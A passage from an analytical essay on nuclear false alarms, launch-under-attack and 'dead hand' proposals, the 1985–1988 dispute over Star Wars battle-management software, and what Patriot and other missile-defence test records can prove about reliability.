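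Such a fault could be in the software that merges satellite and radar data into one picture, or could come from an intruder who feeds false data to both. The 1979 simulation came fairly close, since it appeared on the processed display but not on the direct sensor displays. If a more thorough test had put simulated satellite and radar data on every screen, the officers would have had no real data to compare with the warning.

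Real missile launches could also make the check unreliable. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the early track of one seemed to point towards the United States. If that exercise had taken place during the alert of 3 June, the sensors would have shown actual launches. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, argues that such a coincidence, or serious political tension, might have led officers to launch the bombers or worse.

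Tension matters because officers judge a warning partly by how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose that on a quiet night the chance of an attack in a given hour is one in a million, and the chance of a false warning that gets past the first checks is one in 10,000. An officer who sees such a warning should put the chance of a real attack at about 1%. In a crisis, he may think the chance of an attack in that hour is one in 100, and after the same warning he would put it at 99%. If the true chance beforehand was only one in 100,000, he should put it at about 9%.

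Borning gives an example from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising. American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. The reports came from separate sources and seemed to confirm one another. One American general reportedly feared they might trigger NATO's war plan, which at the time meant a massive nuclear attack.

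### Fire on warning, or have a machine do it

The United States adopted launch under attack as a formal option in 1979, the year of the first false alarm. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) traces the option to a fear that Soviet missiles could destroy American silos and command posts before anyone ordered retaliation. This is still the best argument for launch under attack. An enemy who expects the silos to be empty has less to gain from attacking them, and a President who waits for proof might be dead or out of contact when it arrives.

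Firing missiles on warning requires the warning to be right. In the autumn of 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected that warning systems were "just not good enough" and that missiles fired on warning would hit empty Soviet silos, according to the National Security Archive. He wrote that a telephone call about a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon, which turned out to be another false alarm, made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

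Supporters can reply that the President need not use the option and might reserve it for a crisis, when an attack is more plausible. Borning thought this made matters worse, because a government that trusts its warning system only in a crisis admits that the system is not fully reliable, and would rely on it when officers are least inclined to doubt it.

In the War on the Rocks article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019) start from the same shortage of time as Odom but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that faster and stealthier weapons could leave an American President too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. They propose an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. Their strongest point is that human judgement is no safeguard if the attack is over before anyone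 can exercise it. A guaranteed response might also deter an enemy who hopes to win by killing the leadership.

People stopped these false alarms, although a machine could have applied the same tests. Software that required direct confirmation from the sensors before acting on NORAD's output would not have responded in 1979 or in June 1980. But someone would have had to write that requirement into the program beforehand, and SAC's own instructions did not contain it until after the June alerts. Similarly, in 1960 nobody had thought of the moon when specifying the warning system. An officer who meets an unforeseen case can decide that something is odd and telephone a colleague. An automated system can use only the checks that its designers gave it, and after a mistaken launch it would be too late to add a missing one.

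According to the National Security Archive, the conditions for the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", included nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a bunker would still have had to launch the missiles that transmitted the final orders. False tracks on a screen would not have met those conditions. An American system that acted on explosions would likewise be safer than one that acted on warning data, but it would act too late to save the silos, and speed is the reason for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal.

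### The minutes that AI might save

A less drastic proposal is to leave the decision with people and use AI to give them more time to make it. In Blair's timetable, warning crews take three minutes to make their assessment. If software could do this instantly, and officers briefed the President three minutes sooner, he would have about ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven, which would be a large gain.

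It would not make the independent check happen any sooner, because ground radars cannot detect the missiles until they come within view. The President would therefore have the extra minutes while the satellites were still his only evidence. Those minutes would still be useful if his advisers spent them looking for errors.

Crews' ability to find an error depends on what they can see. Falcone and colleagues imagine a warning operator in 2028 who has less than two minutes to report and can no longer check alerts against raw sensor data, because new machine-learning tools have made it inaccessible. They expect automation bias to be strong in this job, because a program that correctly reports "no attack" every day will seem more accurate than it is. A program trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might also misread a new North Korean one. In June 1980 the crews could tell something was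 wrong because they had direct sensor displays, and saving three minutes with an AI system would not justify removing those displays.

The case for AI is stronger if it does the checking. It could continuously compare every display with the sensor data behind it and raise an alarm when they disagree. NORAD added a similar check after June 1980, using ordinary programs that traced each message through the system. An AI checker would have to use different code and data from the system it checks, or the two could share a fault.

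### Waiting for proof

The retired admiral James Winnefeld proposed "decide under attack", which Falcone and colleagues develop. It removes the need to fire before the enemy's warheads land. On receiving a warning, the President could order a delayed attack. The forces would prepare while officers looked for further evidence, such as confirmation from more sensors or actual explosions. The President would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would carry it out if he died or lost contact.

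Falcone and colleagues argue that the United States can accept the delay. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of silo-based missiles survive a Russian first strike. Many Russian silos would be empty by then, so the surviving missiles would have fewer targets to cover. Under this policy, the false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 would each have passed without harm, because no missiles would have arrived.

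Waiting would still mean losing some missiles, perhaps many if the simulations underestimate the losses. A defender of launch under attack could add that a visible policy of waiting makes the silos a more attractive target. The reply is that submarines at sea would survive in any case, so an attacker would gain little by destroying silos.

Cancelling the order is a harder problem. Falcone and colleagues admit that an enemy might fake a convincing attack on several warning systems, provoke the delayed order, and then cut communications so that the President could not withdraw it. They answer that other means of communication would still work because no warheads would have landed. That is probably true for silos and air bases, but less certain for a submerged submarine, which cannot confirm over its one-way radio link that it has received the cancellation. The part that failed in June 1980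 was also in the communications equipment, and it sent different numbers to different command posts. Under a delayed order, a similar fault could leave one force believing that the attack was still on.

A safer version would prepare the forces but have them wait for a second order before firing. A lost message would then prevent a launch instead of causing one. But an enemy who killed the President before the second order could again hope to escape retaliation, unless the President had authorized someone else to issue it.

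## The dispute over Star Wars software, 1985–1988

After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD had months to find and repair the fault in its warning computers. In 1985, American computer scientists began a public argument about Star Wars, a proposed missile defense system that would have to work the first time it was used, in a single battle lasting about half an hour, with no time for such repairs.

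President Ronald Reagan asked for this system on 23 March 1983, when he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. Its planners imagined weapons in orbit and on the ground that would shoot at Soviet missiles as they rose, at their warheads in space, and at whatever re-entered the atmosphere. That last stage might last only 40 seconds. The "battle management" software running the defence would have to recognise the launches, separate warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons, and judge whether each shot had hit.

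David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years, sat on the panel that advised SDI's managers on computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could build trustworthy battle-management software. He wrote that he could not build it himself, even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 more years of research to change this. He did not object to weapons research in general.

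### Why programs surprise the people who write them

Parnas explained that most traditional engineering relies on continuity, in which a small change in conditions produces a small change in behaviour. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and also holds twenty, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold fifteen. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can handle 999 missiles correctly and stop at the thousandth. A successful test is therefore weak evidence that the program will work in untested cases that look similar.

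Testing every case is also impossible in practice. If a program's behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would finish in 13 days. With 60 conditions, it would need more than 36,000 years.

Programmers manage in spite of this by working through trial and error. As Parnas described it, companies release software once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy managers. Users then find more errors, and programmers correct them. Military software was also repaired in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Parnas thought that software became reliable only through such repairs.

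### The premises of the argument

Battle-management software would have to do without this process, and Parnas gave several reasons why nothing could replace it.

Software that aims weapons contains assumptions about its targets, which affect how it recognises them, how often it reads its sensors, and what it discards as noise. SDI's programmers would have to guess what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like to the system's sensors, and the Soviet Union could change some of their characteristics on the day of the attack. Parnas expected this to cause "subtle but fatal errors".

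The enemy would also attack the defence itself, so nobody could predict which satellites and communication links would still be working. Parnas had seen engineers build programs that kept running after a partial breakdown, but only under four conditions, none of which held for SDI: past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and unrelated, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm.

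Nobody could test the SDI system realistically before using it, because a realistic test would require a nuclear war. Even a small software change to a military aircraft requires extensive ground tests and then flights that closely imitate battle, and errors still appear in combat.

Finally, the war would be too short for anyone to debug the program, so an error that appeared in the first minutes would remain until the end.

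Parnas also worried about size, because the software would be larger than any yet attempted. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990) gives an early estimate of 10 million lines of code and later estimates of more than 40 million. But according to *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), Parnas told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1985 that his argument did not depend on size. A much shorter program would face the same unknown enemy and the same lack of tests.

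The argument draws its force from the combination of these premises. A telephone network meets loads its designers did not foresee, but engineers can repair it afterwards. A space shuttle has little margin for error in flight, but NASA can delay its launch, and no enemy is trying to deceive it. Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel that Parnas had left, offered the shuttle as a comparison at MIT. Parnas answered that the President could not call the Soviet Union to delay a nuclear war.

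### AI, automatic programming and proof

Some of SDI's supporters hoped that better programming methods would make up for the missing tests. Parnas considered three of these methods, starting with AI. In 1985 the term covered two kinds of work. One was writing programs for problems that had previously needed human intelligence. He admired the best of these programs but found no general technique in them that SDI could use. The other was building "expert systems", which follow rules of thumb collected from human experts. He called this approach dangerous because the experts' rules were inconsistent and incomplete, and programmers kept adding rules for cases the old ones did not cover, until nobody could predict what the program would do. SDI might not even have an expert to copy, since he doubted that anyone could reliably pick out warheads by watching objects in ballistic flight.

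Modern machine learning avoids the last problem, because a program that learns from examples may find differences that no expert could describe. But like software for detecting a nuclear attack, it would have to learn from simulations. Its behaviour on unfamiliar data would also be hard to predict, which was Parnas's main complaint about expert systems.

In automatic programming, a person specifies what a program should do and a computer writes it. Parnas thought the claims for it were exaggerated, but his more lasting objection was that nobody had the information needed to write a reliable specification for SDI. The same objection applies to code written by a present-day AI system. The code might contain no programming errors and still fail because its specification described the enemy incorrectly.

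A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks. He had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it rested on extremely unrealistic assumptions. Better tools could allow proofs of larger programs, but a proof still would not show whether the specification described Soviet missiles correctly.

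### The Eastport reply

Parnas's former colleagues answered him in December 1985 in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*. They concluded that technology that could be developed within several years would be enough for the battle-management software, although they also called this software the paramount problem of strategic defence.

They agreed with Parnas more than the public quarrel suggested. They accepted that software of this size would contain errors, and expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write 10 million error-free lines. They also did not think that AI, automatic programming or proofs would be sufficient. They proposed changing the design of the defence until its software became manageable.

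SDI's contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an addition that would make up less than 5% of the cost. Their designs relied on close coordination across the whole system. The Eastport Study Group preferred small groups of satellites that could act on their own, with weapons choosing targets from local sensor data. Two weapons would then sometimes shoot at the same missile. Preliminary simulations suggested that the defence would need about 20% more shots as a result, or about 1,200 instead of the 1,000 needed with perfect coordination. In return, an error in one group would do only local damage, and engineers could test one group and infer how the rest would perform.

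The group supported its case with comparisons to large civilian systems. A bank's computers must keep a consistent record of every transaction, and losing even a small one can invalidate the whole record. A missile defence needs no such record, because a satellite that loses its data can rebuild its picture from new sensor readings. The space shuttle showed that errors need not be fatal, since software faults had delayed launches but none had appeared in the critical code for ascent and descent. The group wanted designers to keep the most critical parts simple and to let the system tolerate errors elsewhere.

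They suggested doing this by having programs reject physically impossible results and having different teams write the same program so that a computer could compare their answers. Software could also report the uncertainty in its results. A count of 600 launches, give or take four, would be a good reason to activate the defence, while 600 give or take 400 would suggest that the sensor readings conflicted.

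The Eastport Study Group proposed several separate simulators in place of a full test. The simulators could check one another, and "red teams" would invent attacks for them. Engineers would also send simulated data through the deployed satellites. This would test the real equipment, but the simulated data could be mistaken for a real attack. The group did not discuss this risk, although the false alarm of November 1979 began when a simulated attack got into a live warning system. The group believed that very thorough simulation could largely replace traditional testing.

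The plan is weak where it infers from one satellite group to all of them, because satellites that never exchange a message can still make the same mistake. The Eastport members saw part of this problem. They wanted different manufacturers to supply different software, and called for research on whether separate programmers tend to make the same errors. But all the manufacturers would have worked from much the same intelligence about Soviet warheads.

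If 100 satellite groups each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, about 90 groups will work and the whole defence is practically certain not to collapse. If instead all 100 groups rely on the same assumption about Soviet decoys, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, the defence has a 90% chance of working completely and a 10% chance of failing completely. Average performance is the same in both cases, and testing one group against imitation decoys could not distinguish them if the imitations were based on the same assumption.

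The group also kept some coordination because it was too valuable to give up. While warheads crossed space, the software would decide which ones to shoot first so that no area below faced too many at once. The members admitted this function would be hard to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulations.

### Lin's article and the 1988 assessment

Herbert Lin brought the dispute to general readers in December 1985 with the Scientific American article *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, which warned that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible. Adams, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the debate in a master's thesis, gives several examples that seem to come from Lin. One is that a specification might tell a program to shoot down Soviet missiles but leave out what to do about one heading for East Germany. Another is that the Pentagon's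 worldwide command network passed messages well enough in routine use but slowed badly during an exercise when more regional centres joined.

According to Adams, analysts estimate a 5% to 50% chance that a correction will introduce a new error. At 20%, correcting 100 errors creates 20 new ones, correcting those 20 creates four, and correcting those four creates about one more. The program improves as long as people have time to keep using and correcting it. A single correction just before a battle would have a one-in-five chance of introducing an error that nobody had time to find.

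Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine the matter. Parnas served on the advisory panel, as did Charles Seitz, an Eastport member who had debated against him at MIT. OTA's *SDI* (1988) found a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The report defined a catastrophic failure as performance at 10% or less of what was expected, so a system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would have failed catastrophically if it destroyed only 1,000.

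They admitted that the 10% threshold was arbitrary, and they did not estimate the probability. The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that a catastrophic failure was likely. This is a stronger claim, because a 10% chance of losing the only defence in a nuclear war would be serious without being likely.

The finding rested on experience with other systems. The long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. No existing system was a good model for a full defence, and the United States had software experience only with defences that intercept warheads at the end of their flight. People who had built large systems also met at an Office of Technology Assessment workshop, where they all agreed that software development should not start without a clear statement of what the system must do. SDI had no such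 statement, partly because its purpose was unsettled, and defending cities would require different software from defending missile silos.

Other experts disagreed. Frederick Brooks, one of the best-known software engineers of the time, told the Senate that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce SDI's software, although he expected no dramatic improvement in those methods. SDI officials told the OTA that the problems were manageable and that the United States had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence without complete system tests. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected the finding and again argued for a decentralised system, with software that programmers could divide into manageable parts.

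Minuteman is a weak precedent for SDI because each missile can do its job alone, and the Air Force can test one by firing it. Aegis is a closer precedent because it also has to track and shoot at incoming weapons. But a fleet can practise with Aegis for years, and if it fails in one engagement, the Navy can correct it before the next.

### What would count as working

Parnas told the MIT audience that by "trustworthy" he meant the everyday confidence a driver has that the car will start when the key turns. Drivers have that confidence because they have started their cars hundreds of times. Seitz argued that engineers understand hierarchical systems well and that dividing software into modules makes it more reliable. Bowyer, who admits he is simplifying, sums up the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". He judges that Seitz never refuted Parnas's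 technical argument. That seems right, but it does not settle the whole dispute, because the two sides also disagreed about how much trust a defence needs.

Adams traces this disagreement to Reagan's speech. Parnas took the President's aim literally, and by that standard a defence that might collapse is a failure. Cohen regarded any progress towards an ultimate defence as a major accomplishment. SDI's managers wanted the first phase to make Soviet planners less sure of what an attack would achieve. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they had never promised to stop every missile.

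A defence that stops half of 10,000 incoming warheads still lets 5,000 through, enough to destroy the cities. But the same defence would make a Soviet attack plan that depends on destroying a particular set of command posts much riskier, because each warhead would have an even chance of failing to arrive. Bowyer notes that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued similarly in 2001 that even a defence that did not work properly would make an enemy think twice.

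Parnas's answer lies in his definition of catastrophic failure, in which the United States relies on the system and then discovers a flaw that leaves it defenceless. Much therefore depends on how having a defence would change a government's behaviour. If it kept its retaliatory forces and remained as cautious as before, an untested defence might be worth having, leaving aside its cost and the enemy's reaction. If it gave up weapons or took greater risks in a crisis, it would need to trust the defence as a driver trusts a car.

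### Proven where, and against what?

Rebecca Slayton later applied the argument to the smaller missile defences that the United States built. American policy since 2010 had called for defences that were both "proven" and "adaptable". In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, she argued that no defence can be both, because a system proven in one setting is not proven in another.

Her explanation starts from Brooks's distinction between physics, which is complicated but has laws that hold everywhere, and software, which has to fit connected equipment, procedures and institutions that follow no general law. When the Pentagon moves a defence to a new region, the software has to exchange data with other radars and other countries' command systems, and each connection can produce new errors. In the first American test that combined several missile defences, the interceptors hit their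 targets, but the computer and communications systems failed to work together properly. Targets can also differ from those used in tests. In 1991, Iraq's Scuds broke up and corkscrewed as they fell, unlike the Patriot's test targets. At Dhahran, the difference that mattered was how long the system had been running.

Slayton's claim is more useful as a warning to ask which differences between battles matter than as a strict rule. Taken strictly, it would mean that nothing is ever proven, since no two battles are alike. Slayton accepts that the improved Patriot of 2003 may count as proven against the missiles it faced in Iraq. Engineers can test whether a system tolerates a new climate or a longer running time, but they have no comparable test for an enemy's secret countermeasure.

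The Federation of American Scientists article also explains why defence against nuclear weapons must meet a higher standard. In the Second World War, air defences that destroyed 10% of the attacking bombers were enough to deter them. Bombers had to fly repeated missions, and at that loss rate only about 35 out of 100 would survive ten. The defenders could also learn from each raid. A nuclear missile makes only one trip, so a defence that stops 10% of the missiles lets 90% through.

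### From defence to attack

Parnas wrote about defence, but an attack on nuclear forces differs in ways that help the attacker. Bowyer compares SDI with other complex systems and treats control of the starting conditions as a separate difficulty. An enemy would control those conditions for SDI, but only partly control them for a fighter jet. In a planned first strike, the attacker controls many of them.

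| Condition | Defence against a surprise attack | Planned first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The enemy chooses | The attacker chooses and can postpone |
| Load on the software | Depends on how many missiles and decoys the enemy sends | Depends mostly on the attacker's own plan |
| Testing | Parts and simulations | Parts, simulations and full rehearsals without live warheads |
| Enemy countermeasures | Some appear for the first time on the day | Some appear for the first time on the day |
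| Repair once it begins | Almost none | Almost none |
| Partial success | May save lives or deter an attack | Leaves the enemy with weapons for retaliation |

Like NASA with a shuttle on the pad, the attacker can rehearse before launch until it rarely finds new errors. This restores much of the trial and error that Parnas considered essential. Rehearsal removes most faults in the attacker's own machinery, such as a drifting clock or a network that slows under heavy load.

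Rehearsal does much less to expose the attacker's mistaken beliefs about the enemy. The attacker has to practise against its own imitation of the enemy's forces. If it wrongly believes that a certain radar cannot detect its missiles, the imitation radar will not detect them either, and every rehearsal will succeed. The enemy also has good reason to keep its best countermeasures secret until a war. Postponing the strike helps only if the attacker discovers its mistake, and in the meantime the enemy may move its weapons or change its equipment. An attacker rushing to pre-empt would also lose much of the benefit of rehearsal.

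The Eastport Study Group used America's offensive missiles as its example of a force that deserves confidence without a full test. The group reasoned that if one type of missile has hit its target in 16 out of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly the same proportion in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. The United States also has several different kinds of nuclear weapon, so a countermeasure against one would not stop the others.

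This reasoning works well for retaliation, because 80 hits out of 100 would still be a catastrophe for the enemy, but in a disarming strike the 20 misses could mean failure. An attack is easier than a defence to test and rehearse, but a disarming strike needs a much higher success rate than retaliation does.

The comparison with existing missiles also assumes that they work separately. The Eastport members thought a defence would be harder to trust than an offensive force if its parts depended too much on coordination. A missile aimed years in advance at a fixed silo needs very little coordination. An attack on forces that move or hide would need much more, because software would have to combine data from many sensors, identify real launchers, and redirect weapons while the enemy jammed and deceived it. Such an attack would have many of the features that made Parnas distrust SDI, although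 the attacker could still choose when to begin.

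## Missile-defence tests and what a test record can prove

The Eastport Study Group was willing to trust a missile that had hit its target in 16 tests out of 20. How much such a record proves depends on the number of tests and how closely they resemble combat. Missile defences provide good public evidence on both points, because the United States publishes many of its test results and has fired some of the same types of interceptor in combat.

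### Six hits out of six

The Federation of American Scientists article reports that the Patriot scored six hits in six range tests before the 1991 Gulf War. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) gives no number but reports the Army's view that the tests were completely successful.

Iraq's missiles were harder targets than those in Patriot's early tests. An Army history, *The Patriot Air Defense System*, describes early tests against a Lance, an American short-range missile, and against a second Patriot that imitated an enemy missile. Iraq fired the Al-Hussein, a Soviet Scud modified to fly farther. In testimony for GAO, *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis (1992) puts its speed at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, compared with 5,200 to 5,900 for the Soviet missile that Patriot's designers had planned for. The Al-Hussein also often broke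 apart as it fell, so five missiles could look like fifteen on a Patriot screen.

In August 1990 the Patriot could not engage the Al-Hussein. The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, changed the software in less than a week, and according to the Army history it went through six new versions during the deployment and the war. Test results apply to the version tested, so there was less test evidence for the Patriots used in combat than the record of six out of six suggests.

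### The score in combat

The Army repeatedly lowered its figures for the Patriot's success after the Gulf War. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* records much of the decline, as does *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, a review by a panel of physicists (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999).

| Date | Official claim |
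|---|---|
| During the war | 100% of Scuds destroyed |
| March 1991 | 96% success |
| May 1991 | 69% success |
| December 1991 | Over 80% success in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | 59% success overall; 52% of warheads destroyed, with high confidence in only 25% |

The early scores relied partly on the Patriot's own computer, which recorded a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the Scud's predicted position. The House committee found that the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a warhead and the computer would still record a probable kill. On the Patriots' first day of operation in Israel, crews reported hits on missiles that then exploded on the ground. At least 45% of the 158 interceptors used in the war were fired at debris or false targets.

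The Army also used damage on the ground as evidence. One of its main reports assumed that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless somebody found damage, although some units never looked. Davis told Congress that the report's findings on damage came from one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and always reached the sites days or weeks late. One photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

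GAO then reviewed the engagements in which the Army was most confident. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports that about 9% of all engagements, or four of about 44, had strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the interceptor came close.

Two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Lewis and Postol (1993), gave the harshest estimate in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*. They studied television footage of 33 interceptors fired at 18 Scuds and found no clear case of a destroyed warhead. Experts whom GAO (1992) consulted said that such footage was unreliable because it did not show depth and was often of poor quality. Peter Zimmerman, another physicist, told Congress that a Scud moves so far between two frames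 of video that even a direct hit looks like a late explosion behind the missile.

Lewis and Postol replied that they had allowed for this. A Scud travels about 70 metres between frames, and they counted a clear miss only when the apparent gap was at least about three times that uncertainty. In one case the gap was nine times the uncertainty, which suggests a miss of about 630 metres. Sullivan and colleagues examined the technical objections to the video study and found most of them weak, though they did not score the engagements themselves and the Army's data remained classified. The low estimates are better supported, but the true figure is unknown because American crews did not routinely record their radar data.

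### The lowest reliability a record supports

If a weapon works with probability *r*, and each test is independent of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *r* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *rⁿ*. A weapon with 50% reliability would pass six tests in a row less than 2% of the time, so six successes are good evidence that its reliability is higher than that. By convention, statisticians often draw the line where a perfect record would have a 5% chance of occurring:

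*rⁿ* = 0.05, so *r* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Six successes in six tests support a reliability of at least 0.05^(1/6), or about 61%, with 95% confidence. The true reliability could be much higher, but six tests are too few to establish that.

When a record includes failures, the calculation adds the probabilities of that record and every better one. The table shows the results for the Eastport Study Group's example and several real interceptors. THAAD is an Army system that intercepts missiles late in their flight, and the SM-3 is a Navy interceptor fired mainly from ships. The homeland interceptors, based in Alaska and California, are meant to stop long-range missiles.

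| Record | Hits | Reliability supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eastport's example | 16 of 20 | 60% |
| Patriot before the 1991 war | 6 of 6 | 61% |
| THAAD, to 2013 | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| THAAD, latest count | 16 of 16 | 83% |
| SM-3 Block I, to 2013 | 19 of 23 | 65% |
| Homeland interceptors, to 2013 | 8 of 16 | 28% |

The 2013 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists article, which used official counts. The later THAAD figure comes from the system's maker, Lockheed Martin, whose *THAAD Media Kit* claims 17 intercepts in 17 tests, one of them with a Patriot interceptor. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops these systems, also calls THAAD's record perfect. The agency's December 2021 summary reports 61 hits in 76 attempts, or 80%, but that figure combines THAAD, the Navy's interceptors and the homeland interceptors, so it is little guide to the record of any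 one of them.

Eastport's missile failed four of its twenty tests and the Patriot passed all six of its tests, yet the two records support almost the same reliability because twenty tests give more information than six.

High reliability takes far more tests to demonstrate. To show 99% reliability with 95% confidence, a weapon needs 299 successes in a row, and to show 99.9% it needs 2,995. With a single failure, showing 99% takes 473 tests. The Missile Defense Agency counted 112 attempts between 2001 and 2021 by interceptors that destroy their targets by collision, including the newer Patriots. At that pace, 299 tests would take more than 50 years, and 2,995 would take more than five centuries.

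A test record also depends on which tests are counted. In *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War*, Sherman (2003) recounts that the Army halted the Patriot's first trials with combat troops in 1983 because the equipment kept breaking down. Raytheon spent months correcting the problems, and the missile flights in the 1984 trials earned a perfect rating. Later tests are a reasonable way to judge the repaired weapon, but only if nobody repeats the series until a good run appears by luck. Official records also exclude tests in which the target malfunctioned. According to the Federation of American Scientists article, targets malfunctioned in more than 11% of missile-defence tests between 2002 and 2008.

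### When the target resists

The formula assumes that a battle resembles the tests. The Patriot's record suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong. GAO found strong evidence of success in 9% of the Patriot's combat engagements. If its reliability on the range had been that low, its chance of hitting six targets out of six would have been about one in two million. Even at the Army's figure of 59%, the chance would have been about 4%. Bad luck in the war could explain part of the gap between the test record and the Army's figure, but hardly the gap between the test record and GAO's. The Patriot almost certainly faced different problems in the war than on the range.

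The next Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3, showed a similar gap before it was used in combat. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reported that the PAC-3 hit 10 of 11 targets in development tests, which check whether the technology works at all, but fewer than half in operational tests, which are meant to resemble combat. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the Patriot hit the target in three of seven tests in 2002 and destroyed it in only two.

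The Army claimed nine Patriot successes out of nine in Iraq in 2003, a better record than the operational tests would predict. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes the analyst Victoria Samson, who objected that the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches. At least part of that difference doesn't count against Patriot, since one missile blew up soon after launch and crews need not shoot at missiles that will land harmlessly. But even nine out of nine would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate against the kind of missile Iraq fired was at least 72%.

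The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) publishes a yearly assessment of all these systems. For fiscal year 2025, DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* says the homeland interceptors can stop "a small number" of missiles that use simple countermeasures. It says the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to imitate combat. Tests have included too little variety in countermeasures, jamming, debris and the number of missiles arriving together. Adversaries also develop new missiles faster than the agency can build targets and computer models to represent them.

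More tests of the same kind cannot make up for missing variety, because test results measure average performance over the conditions testers choose, and a capable enemy looks for the worst condition. Suppose an enemy has 100 possible countermeasures and a weapon can defeat 99 of them. If testers pick countermeasures at random, the weapon will score about 99%. But an enemy who discovers the remaining countermeasure will use it every time, and the weapon will always fail.

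The same problem applies to a disarming strike. An attacker can learn a good deal about hitting a silo from tests against a fixed point in the desert, but much less about submarines, mobile launchers and air defences, whose operators respond to its methods.

### The 1993 limits on software testing

Two papers published in 1993 analysed what testing could prove about software that must almost never fail. Designers of airliners aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that nobody could demonstrate such a rate by running the program and counting failures. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a thousand computers running at once would need about 114 years to complete the test.

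Butler and Finelli also considered models that predict future reliability from the rate at which testers have been finding errors. These models still required enormous amounts of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer who began with no information should believe after a program had run for some time without failing. The answer is that it has about an even chance of running for the same length of time again. In symbols, after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is

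*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

A thousand hours without a failure therefore supports even odds of getting through the next thousand without one. Littlewood and Strigini thought that other evidence, such as good programming practice or a mathematical proof, could strengthen the case, but not enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

The same formula requires less testing for nuclear strike software, which might need to run for only an hour. For a 99.9% chance of getting through that hour, the software must first run for 999 hours, or about six weeks, without a failure. An attacker could easily run it for that long. The harder requirement is that those hours resemble the hour of the attack, which was also the problem at Dhahran.

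### Substitutes for a realistic test

Simulation is the obvious way to get large numbers of tests. A computer could simulate 2,995 attacks in a few days, with more missiles at once than any test range could launch. It can also repeat an attack with small changes, which is a good way to find faults that appear only under heavy load. But, as in an attacker's rehearsals, a wrong assumption about the enemy is repeated in every run.

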